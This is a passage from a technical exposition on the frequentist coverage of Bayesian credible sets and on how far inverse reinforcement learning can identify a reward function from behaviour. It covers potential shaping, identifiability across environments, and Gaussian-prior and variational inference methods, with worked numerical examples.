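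More recent work extends these results. *Bayesian Inference for Initial Heat States with Gaussian Series Priors* (2025) reports that credible intervals for smooth summaries of an initial heat state reach the correct coverage in the limit. *Scalable Bayesian Quadrature via Operator-Adapted Features* (2026) estimates an integral from noisy values of a function. Its intervals have at least the stated coverage when the analyst fixes the evaluation points in advance, and exactly the stated coverage when the points are random.

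### Choosing the smoothness from the data

All of this advice depends on β, which is unknown, so analysts usually estimate a suitable α from the data. In the empirical Bayes method, they choose the α that makes the data most probable, averaging over the functions the prior generates. The resulting posterior contracts at close to the best rate for a wide range of β.

Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2015), in *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets*, found that the error bars adapt equally well for many truths. For the truth in the simulation above, the 95% sets showed good coverage at sample sizes up to 10 billion. But for some truths, which the paper calls "inconvenient", coverage tends to 0 along a sequence of sample sizes.

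These true functions have long gaps in which the components are zero. At a given n, the data reveal components only up to some limit. If the last visible stretch is a gap, the function looks smoother than it is, the method picks too large an α, and the credible set becomes too narrow. In one simulation, the true function had components of 8, 2 and −2 at positions 1, 3 and 50, and no others large enough to detect with any realistic sample. At n = 1,000, the signal from the 50th component is only 0.4 times the standard deviation of the noise, and the detectable components give no sign of it. At such sample sizes, both the estimate and the narrow credible set therefore omit a ripple as large as the third component.

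No cleverer method could avoid the problem altogether. A confidence set cannot be as small as possible for smooth functions and also have guaranteed coverage for rough ones, because such a set would amount to a reliable test of whether the function is smooth, and no such test exists for arbitrary functions. Szabó and colleagues therefore restrict the truths. Their "polished tail" condition requires that from some point on, for every N,

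∑ᵢ≥N uᵢ² ≤ L₀ × (the sum of uᵢ² from i = N to i = 2N)

The components between N and 2N must account for at least a fixed share of the total from N onwards, so the visible part of the function is a fair guide to the rest. For every true function that meets this condition, the coverage of the credible ball tends to 1 if the analyst enlarges the ball by a large enough constant factor.

Szabó and colleagues argue that this condition excludes very little, partly because almost every function drawn from one of their priors meets it. That reassures only someone who already accepts the priors. They also note that changing the far components of any function can turn a convenient truth into an inconvenient one, or the reverse, and that the change can be too small to detect in the data at hand. So the condition is an assumption about the unseen part of the function.

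Nickl objected that the enlarging factor has no known value in practice, whereas practitioners want a simple rule such as discarding the most distant 5% of posterior draws. Nickl and Ismaël Castillo had shown that this rule can give exactly 95% coverage if the analyst measures distance in a way that gives less weight to the rapid components. Szabó and colleagues call this construction elegant but doubt that, given how people now use these posteriors, any method can quantify uncertainty properly without dealing with the trade-off between bias and variance. The difference may be small in practice, since the two kinds of set look much alike in Kolyan Ray's simulations. Nickl also objected that the polished tail condition is stronger than necessary, because confidence sets exist for functions with longer gaps. However, even the weaker conditions restrict the unseen components.

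Later methods have similar limits. *Hyperparameter Selection via Early Stopping for Bayesian Semilinear PDEs* (2025) uses a stopping rule to choose a prior setting from the data and proves that coverage tends to 1, but only for truths whose components follow an exact power law. This excludes truths in which a run of very small components is followed by larger ones that the method could miss.

### Nonlinear and partly unknown forward maps

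Many physical problems are nonlinear. In Darcy flow, which describes water moving through porous ground, the unknown is how easily water passes through the ground at each point, and the data are noisy readings of the resulting pressure. Doubling the unknown does not double the pressure, so the problem can no longer be split into separate components.

In *Frequentist Coverage of Bayes Posteriors in Nonlinear Inverse Problems with Gaussian Priors*, Baek and Papagiannouli (2024) studied credible intervals for weighted averages of the unknown. For some averages in Darcy flow, no estimator reaches the 1/√n rate, so the Bernstein–von Mises theorem fails. They prove that credible intervals can still have at least the stated coverage in the large-sample limit if the truth is smooth enough and the prior is compatible with the forward map. That the theorem fails is therefore not in itself evidence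 that the intervals are wrong.

*Bernstein–von Mises theorems for Bayesian probabilistic numerics* (2026) proves the theorem itself for several classes of differential equations, some of them nonlinear. It also justifies the commonly used Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the MAP estimate. This approximation is exact in the linear problems above, but it needs a proof in nonlinear problems because the posterior is generally not Gaussian.

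The forward map may also contain an unknown constant, such as the rate at which an instrument loses sensitivity. *Efficient Bayesian Inference in Strictly Semi-parametric Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) gives conditions under which Bayesian inference can estimate such a constant efficiently together with the unknown function. One condition is that the data carry some information about the constant even though the function is also unknown. They would carry none if a change in the constant had exactly the same effect on the data as a change in the function.

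### Why the data win in the end

Knapik and colleagues assume that the forward map is known and injective, as do Baek and Papagiannouli for their nonlinear maps. This is why even a bad prior eventually loses its influence. In the simulation with α = 5, the error bars are far too small, but the estimate still approaches the true function, and each component of that function can be estimated from the data once n is large enough. An analyst who doubts the prior can collect more data or try a rougher prior, and a large change in the estimate would be a warning.

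If κ₂ were zero, the second component would be like the quantity with the broken meter, and its posterior would equal its prior at every n. Its true value in the simulation is 0.32, and its prior standard deviation is 0.35 under the rougher prior (α = 1) but 0.022 under the smoother one (α = 5). The 95% interval would therefore contain the true value under the rougher prior and miss it under the smoother one, however large n was, and the analyst could not tell from the record which interval was wrong.

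## What behaviour reveals about a reward function and what it cannot

An unidentified direction is a change in the unknown that leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. In the linear problems above, this would be a component with κᵢ = 0, and the theorems assumed there were none. Reward functions always have unidentified directions, and the Boltzmann model is simple enough that we can list them all.

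### From a reward to choice probabilities

The forward map starts from a reward function f(s, a), a discount factor γ, the randomness λ and the transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. Three equations then determine the person's behaviour:

Q(s, a) = f(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ)

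As before, Q and π are the action values and the policy of the Boltzmann model. V(s) is the value of being in state s. The sum for Q runs over the possible next states, and the sum for V runs over the available actions. The equation for V is called the soft Bellman equation. For a perfect maximiser, V would be the largest Q. The soft V exceeds the largest Q by the amount that the random shocks (or the bonus for variety) are worth to the person, which is at most λ times the logarithm of the number of actions.

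Q and V depend on each other, but Kang proves that the equations have exactly one solution. Starting from any guess and substituting repeatedly multiplies the error by at most γ each time. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce the error to less than 1% of its original size.

Now suppose an analyst knows π, T, γ and λ and wants f. Taking logarithms in the equation for π and substituting for Q gives

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

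The analyst knows every term on the right except V, and the policy does not narrow V down at all. Cao and colleagues prove that, for any numbers v(s), the formula gives a reward whose soft Bellman equation has v as its solution and whose policy is the observed one. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy determines only n(k − 1) of them, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so n numbers remain free, one per state.

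Setting v to zero everywhere gives f = λ log π, the reward of a person who ignores the future. Under this reward, a student who revises every evening would enjoy revision. A different v could explain the same behaviour by making revision unpleasant and the degree valuable. Cao and colleagues point out that many inference methods implicitly assume the short-sighted interpretation.

### Potential shaping

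Suppose one fitting reward has the value function V and another has V − Φ. By the formula for f, the second reward equals the first plus

γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell studied this change in 1999 and called it potential shaping, with Φ as the potential. It adds γΦ(s′) to the reward for entering a state s′ and subtracts Φ(s′) from the reward for leaving it. After discounting, these terms cancel, so every plan that starts in state s₀ changes in value by the same amount, −Φ(s₀).

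For example, suppose a person can spend each day in either of two towns, can stay or move for free, and does not care which town they are in, so all rewards are zero. The discount factor is 0.9. A Boltzmann chooser would move half the time. Now add a potential of 0 for town 1 and 10 for town 2.

| Choice | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in town 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Move from town 1 to town 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
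| Stay in town 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 |
| Move from town 2 to town 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 |

Every plan that starts in town 1 is still worth 0 under the shaped reward, even though that reward seems to describe someone who loves arriving in town 2, mildly dislikes living there and hates leaving. Moving to town 2 and staying earns 9 now and −1 on every later day, and those later losses are together worth −9 today. Moving there and returning the next day earns 9 now and −10 tomorrow, and that −10 is also worth −9 today. A person with the shaped reward would therefore still move half the time.

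The payments cancel only at the discount factor used in the shaping. At a discount factor of 0.5, moving to town 2 and staying there is worth 9 − 1 = 8 under the shaped reward, while staying in town 1 is worth 0, even though the person was indifferent between the two. The shaping now has the same effect on choices as a bonus of (0.9 − 0.5) × 10 = 4 for every day that ends in town 2. A Boltzmann chooser with the shaped reward would therefore pick town 2 on 98% of days, whereas the actual person would still pick it on half of them. A potential of −10 for town 2 would have fitted the original behaviour equally well, but it would now favour town 1 just as strongly.

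### Rewards that depend on outcomes

People often care about an action's outcome as well as the action itself. Suppose a commuter's bus is on time 80% of the time. If being on time is worth 5 and being late is worth −5, the average reward for taking the bus is 3. If being on time is worth 0 and being late is worth 15, the average is also 3. The forward map uses only the average, so no record of this commuter's choices can show whether they prefer being on time or being late.

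In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues call such a change S′-redistribution. It matters only when the outcome probabilities change. If the bus starts arriving on time only half the time, the averages become 0 and 7.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that the disagreement can be arbitrarily large. For any action whose outcome probabilities change, and any average we choose, some reward fits all the old behaviour and gives the action that average under the new probabilities.

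Cao and colleagues write the reward as f(s, a), which removes this ambiguity from the notation. But if the person cares about outcomes, f(s, a) is an average over the possible outcomes, so it changes when the bus becomes less reliable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards give a Boltzmann chooser the same policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping and redistribution. The result holds whether the person allows for their own future randomness, as in the soft Bellman equation, or plans as if all their later choices will be optimal. The rewards connected by these changes form the identified set, which contains every value of the unknown that fits unlimited data equally well. In practice the set is often larger, because a record of someone's behaviour contains no information about states they could not reach. If λ is unknown, the scale of the reward is also unknown, because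 doubling λ and every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

Behaviour still reveals a great deal about the reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that two rewards rank all policies in the same order if they differ only by shaping, redistribution and a positive change of scale. Unlimited data on a Boltzmann chooser therefore reveal the best policy in that environment and which of any two bad policies is worse.

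### Perfect maximisers reveal less

If the person always takes a best action and picks at random among ties, their policy reveals only which actions are optimal in each state, by another theorem of Skalse and colleagues. A commuter who always takes the bus may prefer it by 0.1 or by 1,000. In each town of the two-town example, staying is best, moving is best, or the two tie, so a perfect maximiser can show at most nine patterns of behaviour, however long the analyst watches. A Boltzmann chooser's policy consists of two probabilities, each of which can take any value between 0 and 1.

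Perfect maximisers also avoid places they consider bad, so we can infer little from their movements about those places, except that the rewards there are too low to make a visit worthwhile.

The Boltzmann chooser's apparent mistakes are therefore the evidence about how strong their preferences are. Skalse and colleagues similarly find that when people say which of two courses of events they prefer, noisy answers determine the reward more closely than error-free ones do. They warn that this result relies heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

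### Strong preferences are hard to measure

Even the identified part of the reward can be hard to estimate, as with the two commuters who almost never cycled. With λ = 1, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 of taking the bus imply value gaps of 4.6 and 6.9, but 100 bus rides in a row are only about 2.5 times as likely under the larger gap.

After n choices, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly 1/√(np(1 − p)), where p is the probability of taking the bus. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 takes 16 choices if p is 0.5, about 400 if p is 0.99 and about 4,000 if p is 0.999.

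Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend this to sequences of choices, for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They prove that a weighted squared error of a standard estimator falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories. The weight in each direction is the curvature of the estimator's loss, which reflects how much behaviour changes when the reward changes in that direction. For a single choice with λ = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p). If the curvature is small, the weighted error can be small even when the estimated reward is badly wrong. If it is zero, behaviour does not identify the reward in that direction. They also prove that no estimator can reliably beat the 1/n rate, even if the analyst already knows the reward to within a small neighbourhood.

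The curvature corresponds to κᵢ² in the linear problems, but unlike κᵢ, it depends on the unknown, which here is the reward. The stronger a preference is, the less information each choice gives about its strength. An analyst therefore cannot calculate how much data a study will need without first guessing the reward. The directions with zero curvature, however, are the same for every reward.

### Opposite preferences, nearly identical behaviour

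Skalse and Abate prove a result that sounds much worse. Under any continuous model of choice, two rewards that rank all policies in opposite orders can produce policies as close together as we like. A model is continuous if a small enough change in the reward causes only a small change in the policy, as in the Boltzmann model. They measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0, when the rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. To calculate it, they replace each reward with the smallest one that differs from it only by shaping and redistribution, rescale both to length 1 and halve the distance between them.

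An appendix to the paper explains why. Suppose one person in the two-town example gains 0.02 for every day that ends in town 2, and another person loses 0.02. They rank all plans in opposite orders, but the first picks town 2 on 50.5% of days and the second on 49.5%. These rates are only two standard errors apart even after 10,000 choices. With a smaller reward, the rates would be even closer.

Skalse and Abate call this kind of example "not too concerning by itself", because few people are likely to have rewards so close to zero. But they prove that requiring rewards to be above some minimum size does not rule out the problem, since we can add the same large shaping term to both rewards. With the potential from the earlier table, the first person's four rewards become 0, 9.02, −0.98 and −10, and the second person's become 0, 8.98, −1.02 and −10. Both sets have a length of about 13.5, and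 the two people still behave as before.

The proof therefore uses pairs of people who hardly care which plan they follow, with a shaping term that makes their rewards look large. This makes the theorem less worrying than it sounds. If an analyst mistakes the first person for the second and keeps them in town 1 permanently, the person loses 0.02 a day. At a discount factor of 0.9 this adds up to 0.2, while the random shocks to each day's choice are of order 1. The distance of 1 depends on how the plans are ranked, not on how much is at stake. The theorem also concerns the worst case. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a single bad pair of rewards is enough to violate their definition of robustness, even if the inference works for most rewards.

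For the Boltzmann model, limits on the size of the reward work if the analyst applies them after removing the shaping term. The lower limit excludes near-indifference, and an upper limit is needed because very strong preferences all lead to nearly certain choices. An analyst can see both problems in the record, since choice rates near 50% suggest that the person hardly cares and rates near 100% suggest a strong preference of uncertain strength. The posterior can therefore show this instability, and more data will reduce it. More data would not help if the shift of one percentage point came from a habit that the choice model omits.

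### What a second environment adds

A shaping term cancels only for particular discount factors and transition probabilities, so an analyst can try to expose it by changing them. Cao and colleagues prove that if the same reward governs behaviour in two environments whose discount factors or transition probabilities differ enough, the two policies together determine the reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect any choice.

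"Enough" here means that no change in the reward is potential shaping in both environments unless the potential is constant in at least one of them. We can check this for the two towns with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. Suppose the same change in the reward is potential shaping in both environments, and let x and y be the differences in potential between the towns in the first and second environments. Starting the day in town 2 instead of town 1 changes the shaping term by −x in the first environment and −y in the second, so x must equal y. Ending the day in town 2 instead changes it by 0.9x and 0.5y, so 0.9x must equal 0.5y. Both conditions hold only if x and y are zero, which means the potential is constant in both environments.

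In this example, the reward has three unknown numbers apart from the constant, and the two policies supply four, so the data can contradict the model. If the person's choices in the two environments are inconsistent with each other, no reward will explain both, which the theorem explicitly allows.

Cao and colleagues warn that the recovered reward is reliable only if the equations are well conditioned, so that small errors in the policies do not become large errors in the reward. Suppose the analyst knows the indifferent person's behaviour at a discount factor of 0.9 exactly, and has watched 400 choices at 0.5. The standard error of the estimated gap between the towns is then 0.1. A difference in potential of x would produce a gap of 0.4x, so the standard error of x is 0.25. If the second discount factor were 0.85, the gap would be only 0.05x and the standard error of x would be 2, so a second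 environment that is nearly the same as the first makes x unique in principle but leaves its estimate unstable.

A deadline can replace the second environment. On the last day of a fixed period, the person has no future moves to consider, so their choices reflect only immediate rewards and any terminal reward for the state in which the period ends. In the two-town example with no terminal reward, someone in town 1 with the shaped reward will almost certainly move on the last day, while the indifferent person still moves only half the time. Cao and colleagues, generalising a result of Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, show that a deadline is enough to determine the reward up to a constant when the reward does not change from day to day, the person can reach every state, and their actions lead to sufficiently varied paths. For the two towns, two days are enough. The analyst must also know the terminal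 reward, because an unknown one could be chosen to hide the shaping term again.

### Choosing which environments to use

If the experimenter can build any environment, even a perfect maximiser's behaviour reveals almost everything about their reward function. Amin and Singh describe a procedure for rewards that depend only on the state. It starts with a knockout tournament in which the experimenter pairs up the states and lets the person stay in their current state or switch to the other one in the pair. The choice shows which state they prefer. Each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a second tournament finds the worst.

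The experimenter then offers a gamble in each remaining state. The person can stay there permanently, or accept a probability α of moving permanently to the worst state and 1 − α of moving permanently to the best. The experimenter adjusts α, halving the range each time, until the person is indifferent. If the best state has reward 1 and the worst has reward 0, the state's reward is 1 − α at the point of indifference. With 1,000 states and a precision of 0.01, the procedure takes 27 experiments, with 10 to find the best state, 10 to find the worst and 7 for the gambles.

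That number understates how much data the method needs, because each experiment reveals the person's choice in up to 1,000 states. Amin and Singh consider it unrealistic for an experimenter to control an environment so completely, so they also study one who must choose from a fixed set of environments. Their method always picks the environment guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of remaining reward functions, and it needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy. They tested it on simulated mazes with 100 squares, in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With only one maze, the largest error in any square's estimated value averaged more than 5, even for the best combination of maze and settings they tried.

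Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the same problem for Boltzmann choosers. Their method looks for the environment with the highest curvature in directions where the record so far contains little information. Because the curvature depends on the unknown reward, the method first cycles through all the available environments to estimate the reward roughly. It then repeatedly chooses an environment, observes the person there and updates the estimate.

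They measure success by the loss from acting on the inferred reward instead of the true one. After the initial phase, the worst loss over the available environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the number of environments. In an environment outside the set, a further error may remain from directions that matter there but that none of the available environments reveals. More demonstrations from the set will not reduce this error.

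In the simulations, active choice helped most when the environments differed from one another by uneven amounts. After 100 demonstrations in such a set, the worst loss over 1,000 new environments was 0.24 with a single training environment, 0.20 with cycling and 0.13 with active choice. When the training environments were all about equally different, the losses were 0.18, 0.03 and 0.03, so nearly all the benefit came from having several environments. In a set of 100 random mazes, active choice did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling did with 100. The active-choice figures are for a version that skips the initial cycling. It performed better than the version with the guarantee, which suggests that the theory's requirements are stricter than necessary.

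### What the designs ask of a person

All the demonstrations in these simulations came from programs that followed the assumed model exactly. Villin and colleagues assume that the demonstrator has the same reward in every environment, plans optimally for each one, and has a known λ. They also assume that the analyst knows which features the reward depends on. They can relax the optimality assumption, but this introduces an error proportional to how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal.

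A person would have to know the new transition probabilities as well as the old ones and adjust to them straight away. Commuters probably don't do this on the first morning after a tram line opens. If the analyst waits until they are used to it, their preferences may have changed. Someone who has spent a month reading on the tram may value a seat more than they used to, and the records from before and after the line opened would come from different rewards.

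The active method can make odd requests. Many of the mazes it selected were unsolvable, with walls around every goal. The simulated demonstrator wandered at random in them, and the method correctly inferred that no reachable square was better than any other. A person in such a maze might look for a gap in the wall, sit down or ask to leave, and the method would treat all of this as evidence about which squares they like.

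Changing the discount factor is even harder, because an experimenter cannot set how much someone cares about the future. The analyst could compare two people with different discount factors, but would have to assume that they have exactly the same reward. Alternatively, the experimenter could end the experiment at random. If it stops with probability 4/9 after each day, a discount factor of 0.9 becomes 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5. But the person must believe the stated probability and not care where they are when the experiment ends. The analyst must also know that the original discount factor was 0.9, and Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of human discount rates cover a fairly wide range.

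An experimenter can easily vary bus timetables and small gambles, but the choices that reveal most about a person's values often concern their health, their children or where to live. Experimenters can rarely vary these, and most people face them only a few times. The available environments may therefore leave the reward function undetermined in important directions, which the analyst has to fill in by assumption, for instance with a prior.

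## Methods that put a Gaussian prior on the reward

In the three-meter example, the posterior was Gaussian because each reading was a linear function of the unknown plus Gaussian noise. A choice doesn't have this form. When a commuter takes the bus, we learn that they preferred it, or probably did. We model this as a constraint on the reward or as a choice probability, and either one makes the posterior non-Gaussian. Except in special cases where the posterior has a closed form, the analyst must find its peak, draw samples from it or approximate it with a simpler distribution.

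### A Gaussian with part of it cut off

Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, begin with a perfect maximiser. The inputs are the person's action in every state, the transition probabilities, and a Gaussian prior on the reward r with mean μ and covariance Σ. The likelihood is 1 if r makes all the observed actions optimal and 0 if it doesn't, so the posterior is the prior with part of it cut off. For a known policy, the optimality conditions are linear inequalities in r. The MAP estimate therefore minimises

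(r − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(r − μ)

subject to those inequalities. This is a convex quadratic programme, which standard software solves efficiently. It keeps the Tikhonov penalty but has constraints in place of the misfit.

Suppose the values of the bus and the bicycle have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The bus's value minus the bicycle's then has a prior standard deviation of 1.41. Observing a bus ride rules out negative differences, which leaves a posterior with its peak at 0 and its mean at 1.13. The MAP estimate is therefore that the commuter values the two equally. More bus rides would not change this posterior, but one bicycle ride would rule out everything except exactly equal values.

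The same thing happens in larger problems. If the prior mean is zero, the reward closest to it that satisfies the inequalities is zero everywhere, which is the constant reward that Ng and Russell wanted to avoid. The method gives an informative answer only if the analyst chooses a prior mean that already favours some states over others.

### A Laplace approximation for one comparison

For incomplete or noisy records, Qiao and Beling adapt a softer likelihood from Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*. The data there are pairwise choices, the kind of data that also trains reward models for language models. Each option x has an unknown value f(x) with a Gaussian process prior, and independent noise of variance σ² disturbs both values at each comparison. The probability of choosing v over u is then

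Φ((f(v) − f(u)) / √2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. This is close to the Boltzmann model for two options, but with Gaussian shocks.

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian that has the same peak and the same curvature there. To apply it to one bus ride, keep the priors above, set σ to 1 and let z be the gap divided by √2. The prior on z is then a standard Gaussian and the probability of taking the bus is Φ(z), so the negative log posterior is

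S(z) = z²/2 − log Φ(z) + constant

Here φ is the standard Gaussian density and h is φ(z)/Φ(z). The slope of S is z − h, which is zero at the posterior's peak, z = 0.506. The second derivative of S is 1 + h(h + z), which equals 1 + 2 × 0.506² = 1.512 at the peak. The approximate variance of z is 1/1.512 = 0.661, and its standard deviation is 0.813. Multiplying the peak value and the standard deviation by √2 gives a gap of 0.72 ± 1.15.

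The exact posterior for this example has a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 1.17. Its 95% interval runs from −1.42 to 3.17, while the Laplace interval runs from −1.54 to 2.97. The approximation misses some of the skew towards large gaps but is otherwise good.

With many options, the approximate covariance is (Σ⁻¹ + Λ)⁻¹, where Λ is the curvature of the negative log likelihood at the peak. This curvature depends on the choices, unlike in the linear problems. For example, if the prior on the gap were centred two standard deviations in favour of the bus, a bus ride would reduce the standard deviation from 1.41 to 1.35, but a surprising bicycle ride would reduce it to 1.07.

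Qiao and Beling's formula for the variance of the reward in a new state leaves out Λ. It would apply if someone had measured the rewards in the observed states directly, with noise σ. Its error bars can therefore shrink even for changes to the reward that no choice reveals, such as adding a constant to every reward.

The Laplace approximation does not always work as well as it does for one bus ride. Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, compared it with long sampling runs on the closely related task of sorting cases into two classes. They found that expectation propagation, another approximation method, had advantages.

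Later work has extended the pairwise model. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) combines a Gaussian-process reward with actively choosing which comparisons to show a person. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) also covers people who cannot tell similar options apart and people with several conflicting utilities.

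### Sampling reward functions

Choices in a Markov decision process are harder to handle, because each action value depends on rewards in many later states. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a Boltzmann likelihood and draw samples from the posterior. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, starts from a random reward vector on a grid and repeats three steps:

1. Propose a neighbouring reward vector on the grid.
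2. Check whether the current policy is still optimal under the proposed reward, and update the policy if it isn't.
3. Move to the proposed reward if its posterior density is higher. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two densities.

After enough steps, the visited rewards form an approximate sample from the posterior, which the analyst can use to estimate means and intervals. Small steps save time because they usually change the optimal policy little, if at all.

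Ramachandran and Amir prove that the sampler converges quickly under a uniform prior, but only if the largest allowed reward shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of states. This limit affects the error bars, although they consider it harmless because rescaling the rewards afterwards does not change the best policy. With 1,000 states, rewards of at most 0.001 in magnitude, a discount factor of 0.9 and λ = 1, two action values can differ by at most 0.02, so a person would choose the better of two actions at most 50.5% of the time. The guarantee therefore applies to people who choose almost at random, and rescaling their posterior does not produce the posterior for someone with strong preferences.

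Ramachandran and Amir ran experiments on simulated agents in random environments with 10 to 1,000 states. They measured the distance between the estimated and true rewards, and the value lost by following the inferred policy. Both were much smaller than for Ng and Russell's algorithm. They also checked the posterior in a 16-state environment, by plotting sampled rewards for two states next to the true rewards of simulated agents that had produced the same behaviour. The two sets of points looked alike. This is evidence that the sampler works when the agents come from a known simulation, but the comparison was made only by eye and for two rewards.

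### The posterior mean against the MAP estimate

An analyst with a sample of rewards still has to choose a policy. Ramachandran and Amir show that the best policy for the posterior mean reward minimises the expected loss. The value of any fixed policy is linear in the reward, so its average value over the posterior equals its value under the average reward.

Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue for using the MAP estimate rather than the posterior mean. Their example has five states in a row. One action usually moves right and the other returns to the leftmost state. The true reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, which makes moving right the best action everywhere. The MAP estimate gives this policy, but the posterior mean makes returning the best action in the leftmost state.

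Ramachandran and Amir's result concerns the average loss over all rewards in the posterior, whereas Choi and Kim fix one true reward, so the two results don't contradict each other. Choi and Kim's example also favours the MAP estimate, because the Gaussian priors peak exactly at the true rewards, while limiting the rewards to between 0 and 1 moves the prior means to about 0.47 and 0.54. Still, the posterior mean did even worse with a uniform prior.

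Choi and Kim also show that many earlier methods compute a MAP estimate under some prior. Maximum margin planning, which finds a reward under which the observed behaviour is better than the alternatives, corresponds to a Gaussian prior, while maximum entropy methods correspond to a uniform one. To cover all these methods, Choi and Kim use a likelihood proportional to exp(βf), where f is each method's measure of fit.

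As with Tikhonov regularisation, the same MAP estimate can have different error bars. Raising β and narrowing the prior to match leaves the estimate unchanged but makes the posterior narrower.

The experiments show that a good policy reveals little about the accuracy of the reward. In one set, Choi and Kim divided a 24-by-24 grid into 36 regions and drew a reward weight for each from a Gaussian with variance 0.1. The distance between the true weight vector and the MAP estimate under the Boltzmann likelihood was 0.83 with that Gaussian as the prior and 4.45 with a uniform prior. Guessing zero for every weight would have given a distance of about 1.9. Yet the resulting policies lost about the same value, 0.16 with the Gaussian prior and 0.13 with the uniform one.

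### Gaussian-process rewards for unseen situations

Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, make the reward a function of features, such as a car's speed and its distance from the nearest police vehicle. This lets them predict rewards in states that never appeared in the demonstrations, which they couldn't do with a separate reward for every state. The algorithm takes demonstrations, features and transition probabilities as input. It adjusts the reward values at a chosen set of points, and the weight of each feature in the kernel, until the demonstrations are probable under the soft Bellman equation and the reward is plausible under the Gaussian process. It then uses the rewards at those points to predict rewards elsewhere.

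In a full Bayesian treatment, the rewards elsewhere would remain uncertain even if the values at the chosen points were known. Levine and colleagues set that remaining variance to zero to make the calculation manageable, and keep only the best-fitting values at the points themselves. The output is therefore a single reward function, even though the method uses a Gaussian process. They note that the omitted variance could support more cautious policies or show where more demonstrations would help.

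Fitting the kernel also makes the constant reward a solution again. If the prior variance and the rewards shrink towards zero together, the objective grows without limit, because the prior density at a reward near zero becomes very large. Levine and colleagues prevent this by adding a penalty on the kernel settings, since the demonstrations alone would not keep the prior variance away from zero.

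The tests measure how much value a policy loses under the true reward, both in the original environment and in new ones. On 32 by 32 grids with coloured objects, 16 demonstrations were enough for the inferred reward to perform as well as the true one. The algorithm also did better than earlier methods on human demonstrations in a driving simulator. The true reward was known there because the drivers were following a set task, which was to drive as fast as possible but slow down near the police. The result is therefore not evidence about how those drivers value speed in their own lives.

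### Variational methods

Sampling becomes very slow in large environments, where each proposed reward may require solving the planning problem again. Variational inference instead fits a distribution from a convenient family, such as the Gaussians, by adjusting its parameters to bring it close to the posterior.

Chan and van der Schaar (2021) introduced such a method, AVRIL, in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. One neural network gives the mean and variance of the reward in each state, and another gives a single set of action values. A penalty with weight λ (not the randomness parameter of the Boltzmann model) keeps the rewards and action values consistent. Chan and van der Schaar acknowledge that using one set of action values for a whole distribution of rewards is "theoretically suspect".

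"Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tests AVRIL on intensive-care records, where it predicted doctors' decisions to put patients on ventilators or give them antibiotics at least as accurately as the competing methods. The doctors' true rewards are unknown, so this test could not check whether the error bars were the right size. In a small gridworld with known rewards, the standard deviation was high where there were few demonstrations, as it should be, but the error bars could still be far too narrow or too wide.

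Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that AVRIL's posteriors over the reward are too narrow, because fixing the action values at one estimate leaves the uncertainty about them out of the reward's variance. In a test on a grid of nine squares, AVRIL's standard deviation was below 0.2 in five squares where a sampler gave standard deviations between 40 and 64. Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.5 reduced AVRIL's standard deviation to below 0.001 in eight squares, while lowering λ to 0.1 gave a posterior close to the prior.

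Their own method, QVIRL, starts with a joint Gaussian distribution over the action values Q. The reward follows from the Bellman equation for a person who expects to choose optimally later on:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

Going from action values to rewards takes one step, whereas going from rewards to action values requires solving the planning problem. But the maximum of several Gaussian variables isn't Gaussian. Bajgar and colleagues use Charles Clark's 1961 method, which approximates the maximum of two Gaussian variables with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance, then includes the remaining actions one at a time.

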